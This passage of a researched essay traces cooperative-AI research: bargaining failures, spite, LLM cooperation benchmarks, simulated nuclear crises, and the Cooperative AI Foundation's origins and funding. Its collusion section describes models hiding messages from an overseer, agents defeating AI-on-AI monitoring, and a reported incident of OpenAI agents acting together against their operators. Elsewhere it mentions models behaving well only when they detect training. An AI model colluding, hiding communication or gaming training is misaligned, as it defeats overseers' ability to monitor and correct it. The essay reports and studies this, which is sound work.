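which is more than 5 whenever p is below ½. A country A that thinks strength is unlikely will therefore make the low offer, and will end up at war whenever it is wrong.

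A strong country B could seemingly solve this easily by inviting inspectors. Economists showed in the early 1980s that the ability to prove private information can be enough to make everyone reveal it. The strongest have a reason to prove their strength, then the next strongest do, until anyone who stays silent looks weak.

Here, though, inspectors would also discover a weak point in country B's defences. Country A knows that the weak point is in one of two places but won't risk a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack. Country B may therefore prefer war to an inspection, even though it is strong and could prove it.

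The solution is to make the disclosure conditional. Country B reveals everything if, and only if, country A has bound itself to divide the territory according to the true odds and not to attack the weak point. A strong country B could then get 7 and country A 3, which is 2 more for each than they expect from war. In general, the agents need to be able to:

- bind themselves to a plan that depends on the other agents' plans
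- prove their private information, with no possibility of faking it
- reveal it only to agents that have made the required commitments
- base their choices on a random signal that everyone trusts, such as a public coin toss.

Under these assumptions, Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least what it could expect while the others punished it. The punishers share their private information with one another but not with the offender. Agents can therefore reach efficient deals without an outside mediator, including deals that would otherwise fail because one of them had a reason to lie.

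The theorem does not imply that agents will choose an efficient deal. Wasteful outcomes can meet the same two requirements, so they can be equilibria too. There may also be many efficient equilibria that favour different agents, so agents could still have the disagreements about fairness that Stastny and colleagues studied.

Conditional disclosure is also circular, because each agent will reveal its secrets only if the other does. Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that simulate one another. Each usually cooperates only if it finds that the others would cooperate with it, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. A shared random signal makes all copies stop checking at the same moment. A cheat can sometimes profit from the unchecked cooperation, but if ε is 1%, its expected gain is at most about 2% of the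 largest payoff in the game.

In practice, an agent would have to prove that the code it has shown really controls its behaviour. Showing the code might also reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect. One proposed safeguard is to put copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only the agreed results. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything else. A neural network's commitments may also be encoded in millions of numbers that a rival's system cannot interpret. Separately trained systems may be unable to verify each other unless their developers have planned for it. Di Giovanni and Clifton accept that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet their assumptions, and offer the result as an ideal to work towards.

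### Incompatible demands and spite

Even perfect disclosure and commitment would not remove the last two causes of conflict listed in the table. For example, two systems might each commit to a minimum share of 100 units before learning what the other has done. A modest system insists on at least 40 and a tough one on at least 60. Two modest systems split the units equally, a tough system gets 60 when it faces a modest one, and two tough systems fight and get nothing.

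Suppose two modest systems get 50 each when they meet, a tough system gets 60 and a modest one 40, and two tough systems fight and get nothing. If 80% of systems are modest, a modest one expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48 and a tough one expects 0.8 × 60 = 48, so neither has a reason to change. Yet one meeting in 25 ends in a fight. Even if the systems know these odds exactly, being more intelligent would not let them know which kind of opponent they will meet next.

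This is the commitment race described in CLR's agenda, and Clifton thinks more sophisticated commitments could reduce the danger. A system could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if the first demands clash, and to a third if the second fails. Safe Pareto improvements serve a similar purpose. But someone has to adopt these safeguards before the dangerous commitment is made, and even a capable system might fail to do so if it is rushing to commit.

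Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, make every other cause of conflict worse because they leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war. In the territorial dispute from CLR's agenda, any division that gave Row between 5 and 9 was better than war for both countries. If each country also counts half of the other's payoff as a loss to itself, that range shrinks to between about 6.3 and 7.7, a third of its former width. If each counts all of the other's payoff as a loss, only one division remains, and it is no better than war for either country.

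Training might give an AI system spiteful preferences. If developers keep only the highest-scoring of several agents, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by giving up 1 point to make its closest rival lose 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that evolution may have favoured spite and hostility towards outsiders in people for similar reasons.

CLR's analysis disagrees in an important way with the 2020 programme about competition between groups. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that strong competition may be a valuable way to teach agents to cooperate, since it seems to have driven many of the great advances in cooperation among living things. They recognise that it may teach coercion too. CLR's analysis adds that competition may also give agents a reason to use coercion, and that the skill is only dangerous when they have such a reason.

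### Would alignment make the work redundant?

The second condition in CLR's analysis concerns the natural objection that an aligned AI system would avoid conflict by itself. If the system does what its overseers want, and they don't want a war, it should avoid one or at least ask them first. It would also be a very capable research assistant, so people could leave the theory of bargaining to it.

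The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that an aligned system would start a war its overseers would reject on reflection only if two things went wrong. First, the system would have to lack some cooperative ability or misunderstand what its overseers want. Second, consulting them would have to fail to prevent the mistake. Consultation could fail because a crisis has left nobody able to answer, because the system's own advice has distorted the overseers' judgement, or because they approved a design years earlier without realising that it could not make credible commitments.

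CLR also has several replies to the suggestion that future assistants could do the research:

- Alignment may fail early, in which case there will be no trustworthy assistants.
- Competition may push developers straight to very powerful systems, without a series of weaker helpers along the way.
- Early aligned systems will themselves have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could lock in a bad approach.
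- Events may move too fast to leave time for research.

Torges likewise argues that people cannot safely delegate the problem to AI systems. Clifton and colleagues nevertheless concede that aligned assistants could do much of the work later, and recommend giving low priority to questions that can wait. The objection is therefore quite strong against research on the finer points of fair division, but weaker against research on irreversible commitments, since a system might make one before anyone thinks to ask for advice. CLR's modest suggestion is a manual to help overseers recognise and discourage dangerous kinds of reasoning about commitments.

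CLR thinks developers may still be able to influence how an AI system behaves in conflicts if alignment fails. Even if nobody can predict exactly what goal a misaligned system will learn, developers can avoid rewarding it for harming rivals. They would have to do this early, before the system starts behaving well merely because it detects that it is in training. Whether a lack of spite learned at that stage would last is an open question, and CLR admits that steering a misaligned system in this way looks difficult.

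### What language models do

In DeepMind's first experiments, larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which suggested that capability has no single effect on cooperation. Tests on language models in 2026 also had mixed results.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two open models, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B, in a bargaining game where players divide items without talking and lose out when both claim the same one. The larger model did substantially better on its own payoff, the players' joint welfare and coordination. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve payoffs or joint welfare.

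*CoopEval* tested every pairing of six models in social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. Without arrangements that reward cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most of the games. The results changed when the models could use such arrangements. In the table below, 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

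| Arrangement | Average of six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Records of new partners' past moves | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| A mediator that can play for them | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
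| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.06 |

(A score below 0 means that others exploited the model, and a score above 1 means that it did better than it would have if everyone had cooperated.)

The newer models made much better use of the mediator than GPT-4o did, and mostly better use of contracts. They had little or no advantage when they met new partners and could see only records of past behaviour. The researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. The average score rose to at least 0.99 with a mediator, contracts or repeated play, but fell to 0.02 without any of them.

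This supports part of the broad-competence hypothesis. Selfish but capable models can cooperate very well when the rules reward cooperation, and competition then favours the models that cooperate. But those rules came from researchers, who supplied the mediator and enforced the contracts, although the models proposed and voted on the terms. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium under every arrangement.

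A difference between the games may explain why contracts succeeded here but made crashes in Chicken more common in the high-stakes tests by Cobben and colleagues. All four games in CoopEval are social dilemmas, in which a contract can reward the one cooperative outcome that everyone wants. In Chicken, each player would rather commit first and make the other yield.

Payne (2026) tested threats directly in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The choice did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

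| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, an accident had escalated an already extreme action. The simple case for deterrence leaves out this kind of error.

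Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18% of the actions that used the weapons. If AI systems behaved like this in a real crisis, improvements in their ability to threaten would not cancel out through deterrence.

Trusting the other side's word did not reliably help either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, but their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

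Payne did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so the experiment cannot show that capability makes escalation more likely. The rules may also have encouraged aggression, because every game had a winner and a model could win by launching a nuclear strike on the last turn. In Fearon's puzzle, war is a loss that both sides would make concessions to avoid, whereas in this simulation one side could come out of a nuclear war ahead.

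## Where the two groups came together

By the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wanted to apply DeepMind's kind of experiment to its own problem. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* proposed building a research field around bargaining between learning agents, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. CLR was also considering a separate machine learning lab for multi-agent safety and an academic institute, perhaps for decision theory and AI. By early 2022, there was a new foundation and a new university lab, and a donor that CLR advised had promised nearly all the money for both.

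### The workshops and the joint paper

Ideas from both groups first appeared together in December 2020 at the first Cooperative AI workshop, held at NeurIPS, for which Dafoe and colleagues had prepared their programme. The workshop papers included one by Oesterheld and Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, a proposal that grew out of the Center on Long-Term Risk's concern about threats. Oesterheld had developed some of its ideas at the Center, then called the Foundational Research Institute.

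The second workshop, in 2021, included Stastny and colleagues' paper on agents that disagree about fairness, which had authors from both groups. They included Clifton of CLR and Dafoe, who had by then moved to DeepMind. Dafoe was the only author at DeepMind, and the other five had all worked for CLR or received money from its grant fund. The paper is good evidence that Dafoe took CLR's objection to social dilemmas seriously, but weaker evidence that DeepMind's other researchers did.

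### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Dafoe, Graepel and their co-authors had announced a shared institution, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a few months earlier in their *Nature* comment of 4 May 2021. The charity would support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and it had a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit.

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised the Swiss funder, which made the $15 million commitment partly on their recommendation, according to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Three CLR employees then formed a team to set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student and 2021 CLR summer fellow, joined them and is now the foundation's research director. CLR depended on the same funder for its own budget and warned that it might face serious difficulties without that support.

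Ruairi Donnelly co-founded the funder, chaired CLR's board, and was one of five prospective trustees the Cooperative AI Foundation named in 2021. The others were Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The funder had also invested in Anthropic, again partly on CLR's advice.

Amodei and Donnelly are not on the board today. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists six trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Graepel, Clifton and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Four of them co-wrote the *Nature* comment. Leibo and Hughes are among the foundation's advisers. Clifton now works for the funder, which has changed its name twice and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. So CLR's circle provided the money and the first staff, but most of the trustees come from the group that proposed the field.

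The funder was much richer than either of the charities it supported. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, titled with the funder's name at the time, puts its assets at about $200 million in July 2022. Some of this wealth came from digital tokens issued by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year, where Donnelly had been chief of staff. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, Donnelly took $562,000 of salary in tokens, at an employee price of 5 cents each, and had FTX send them to the funder. The funder made millions by selling them after public trading opened at $1. According to the law firm Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer replied that the tokens were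 unpaid wages and never FTX's money, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct.

CLR's ideas also seem to have influenced what the Cooperative AI Foundation funds. Dafoe and colleagues had started from the hypothesis that broad gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. The foundation is more selective and wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that raise welfare in many settings than on skills that are equally useful for deception or coercion. In 2021 CLR was trying to work out what differential progress on cooperation would mean, and hoped the foundation would use the results. CLR was not the only source of this caution, since the 2020 workshop's call for papers, which the foundation keeps on its website, had already included exclusion, collusion and coercion as research topics.

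### The Carnegie Mellon lab

The foundation's first major grant went to Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, who was moving from Duke University to Carnegie Mellon. Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced that Conitzer would lead a new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, with $500,000 from the foundation and $3 million from the Swiss funder. Oesterheld became its assistant director, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Emery Cooper, one of CLR's three research leads in 2022, also moved there.

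The Cooperative AI Foundation funded multi-agent learning as well as game theory. In its *Announcements*, the foundation lists the lab's grant alongside one of $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford. Foerster had developed LOLA, the learning method used in the 2021 paper.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out a research agenda that draws on both programmes. It cites Dafoe and colleagues together with Clifton's agenda to support the case for building cooperative AI. The 2020 programme had argued that alignment is not enough when several principals disagree. Conitzer and Oesterheld open with a stronger version of this argument, showing that even agents with almost the same goal can produce a terrible outcome.

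Their example is the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two agents jointly provide a service and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about this quality. Each agent also cares about it, but gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if the numbers are equal.

If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. An agent gains by undercutting at every level above 0, because it loses 1 in quality and gets 2 more in bonus. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each and leaves people with a worthless service. A finer scale makes the problem worse, because if quality could vary in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.04 would be enough to bring it down to 0.

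This is a social dilemma, since both agents prefer high quality to low. The first remedy Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss is repeated play, which was also the simplest institution in the 2020 programme. They doubt that it is enough, because a nuclear war happens only once, and because in simulations of people who hear about one another's behaviour through a social network, a gradual change in conditions could make everyone suddenly stop cooperating.

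Their other remedies make more use of the ways in which software differs from people, as CLR's work had done:

- **Disarmament.** Two agents take turns to give up dangerous options, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Software agents could do this by adding lines of code that rule out certain strategies.
- **Reading code.** Agents that can inspect each other's programs can make cooperation conditional, as in the program games that Clifton's agenda describes.
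- **Similarity.** An agent that plays against a near-copy of itself may treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.
- **Simulation.** An agent that might be inside another agent's simulation has a reason to behave well in case the other is testing it.

Similarity leads to cooperation only if the copies are similar enough. Suppose an agent and its copy play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects 3r from cooperating and r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above two-thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Those who reject it argue that the agent's choice has no effect on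 its copy, so the agent should defect however similar they are.

Simulation could help when one side has to trust the other. Suppose one player can send $10 to a second, who receives $30 and can return any part of it. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first sends nothing and both miss out. But if the first player can simulate the second before deciding, an AI system in the second position can't be sure that it is in the real game. If it is in the simulation, returning $15 persuades the first player to send the real money.

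All these remedies can create several equilibria, and each player may choose the one that suits it best. Like CLR, Conitzer and Oesterheld want researchers to address this problem "head-on". They also raise a problem closer to DeepMind's original question. In experiments with repeated games and with agents that can read each other's programs, standard learning methods usually settled on mutual defection, even though cooperative equilibria existed. Researchers therefore need to get agents to learn a good equilibrium as well as prove that one exists.

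### One scheme for social dilemmas and bargaining failures

In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the fullest joint statement by people from both groups. It has 44 authors, led by Hammond. Clifton was one of the organisers, Leibo, Hughes and Oesterheld were major contributors, and Conitzer was an adviser. Hammond et al. explain that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. Many of the contributors had ties to the foundation, which helps explain why the two groups' concerns appear together.

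The scheme sorts failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals:

| Is cooperation desirable? | The agents' goals | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The same | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Partly in conflict | Conflict |
| No | The same or partly in conflict | Collusion |

**Miscoordination** is the simplest type. Hammond et al. demonstrated it with two language models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one to follow American rules and pull over to the right, and the other to follow Indian rules and pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. CLR measured the same kind of failure with cross-play, but here the models had no conflict of interest. Because the researchers chose incompatible rules deliberately, the result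 shows how badly such a mismatch can go, not how often it will occur.

**Conflict** means any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto-optimal. Examples include an overfished lake and a war that leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would have. The report therefore treats DeepMind's social dilemmas and CLR's bargaining failures as cases of one problem, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all of them.

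Hammond et al. describe a social dilemma test in which 15 language models shared a fishery, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases. They connect the result to Leibo and colleagues' 2017 experiments because the models could react when others took too much, and often did so by taking more. The test dates from 2024, so it is better evidence that the problem carries over to language models than of how today's models would perform.

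The scheme covers bargaining in two places. It gives wars and extortion as examples of conflict, and includes the reasons bargaining fails in a separate list of seven risk factors. Two of these factors, unequal information and difficulties with commitment and trust, closely match Fearon's explanations of war. A third, selection pressure, includes competition that might make AI systems spiteful. The other four concern networks of agents, unstable feedback between them, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security. Separating failures from their causes makes sense because the same cause can lead to different failures, as when private information starts a war or makes friends miss a meeting.

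But the definition of conflict fits CLR's central concern poorly, because it excludes successful extortion. When the target in Clifton's example of extortion gives in, no alternative is better for both sides, so the outcome is Pareto-optimal and does not meet the definition. A threat counts as conflict only if it is carried out. The report sensibly lists extortion as an example of conflict anyway. CLR's normalised score would also miss successful extortion.

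The terms can also cause confusion. Clifton's 2022 analysis used "miscoordination" for two sides that bind themselves to incompatible demands. Such sides usually have different goals, so the 2025 scheme counts the same failure as conflict. This difference also affects the forecast. Hammond et al. expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' own goals lead them away from the outcome people want.

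The report's suggested remedies for conflict also combine the two programmes. A single paragraph on cooperative dispositions mentions Hughes and colleagues' work on inequity aversion and Oesterheld and Conitzer's on safe Pareto improvements. Hammond et al. note that remedies like the first, which require everyone to use the same learning method or to change their agents' goals, are unlikely to help if rival companies build the agents.

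### Collusion

Both groups had started from cases in which more cooperation would be better. They knew that more cooperation is not always better, but they gave this little attention. In the 2023 agenda, for instance, Conitzer and Oesterheld mention it only in a footnote. Hammond et al. make undesirable cooperation one of the three main types of failure and name this as a difference from earlier research on cooperative AI.

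Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. AI systems may learn to collude because it benefits them, without an agreement or any instruction from their owners. Many German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to a study that Hammond et al. describe, adopting it raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. They consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

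A second danger is that some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these methods stop working if the two cooperate. Monitoring their messages may not be enough. In an experiment that Hammond et al. cite, one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that a second model could read it and an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the results are evidence that models can hide messages but not that they would do so unprompted.

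In July 2026 many OpenAI agents acted together against their operators' wishes, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. Neither DeepMind's early experiments nor CLR's agenda had focused mainly on this kind of failure, in which agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

### Suffering and norms

The two groups never adopted the same ultimate aim. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in *About us* that its main ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, and that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. The foundation's aim is "the benefit of all". The 2025 scheme sorts failures by the agents' goals, not by how much suffering they cause, so a failed business deal and a carried-out threat of torture both count as conflict. Someone with CLR's priorities would still need to rank them.

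Leibo and colleagues kept their own interest in how groups of people and agents develop norms. The review of cooperation research that Leibo co-wrote in 2024 and Hughes's 2025 experiment on reputation dealt mainly with human behaviour. Hammond et al. also cite Leibo's work for the view that agents need norms and conventions where communication is impossible or insufficient. They add that even "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's payoff, can make a group more robust. A newcomer who sees others enforce a pointless rule learns that they probably enforce important ones too.

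CLR's researchers had used "norm" for something a designer can write down. For DeepMind's researchers, a norm was more often a habit that a population had learned, such as settling on a single colour of berry in Köster and colleagues' game. CLR's approach suits two companies that have to agree on a standard before release, while DeepMind's suits a large population in which nobody can set one.

### The work of 2025 and 2026

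Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025, according to CLR's review of that year. CLR now has two lines of research. The conceptual one continues the work on safe Pareto improvements and looks for ways to get AI systems to use them to prevent catastrophic conflict. The empirical one studies how language models acquire harmful "personas", or characters. In its *Summer Update 2025*, CLR gives spite as an example of the traits it wants to find, and warns that many obvious ways of reducing s-risks could backfire.

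The empirical work has moved somewhat away from bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists papers on how training shapes a model's motives, including one on inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted later. This work relates to the older agenda because preventing spite could reduce conflict even if nobody solves the bargaining problem.

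DeepMind has continued to build shared tools for studying groups of agents. It released a second version of Concordia, the simulator used in the 2024 contest, in August 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. In June 2026 it became a partner in a fund of up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million in four areas:

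- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the behaviour of large networks of agents, including how they fail and what abilities emerge in them
- systems for identity, reputation and commitment between agents
- ways to monitor agents after release and limit the harm they do together.

The call starts from an argument both groups had made by 2020, that making each model safe and aligned is not enough. DeepMind's first experiments had two players and CLR's main examples had two countries, but the Cooperative AI Foundation is now asking how to keep a world of "millions of interacting agents" safe when many different organisations have built them.
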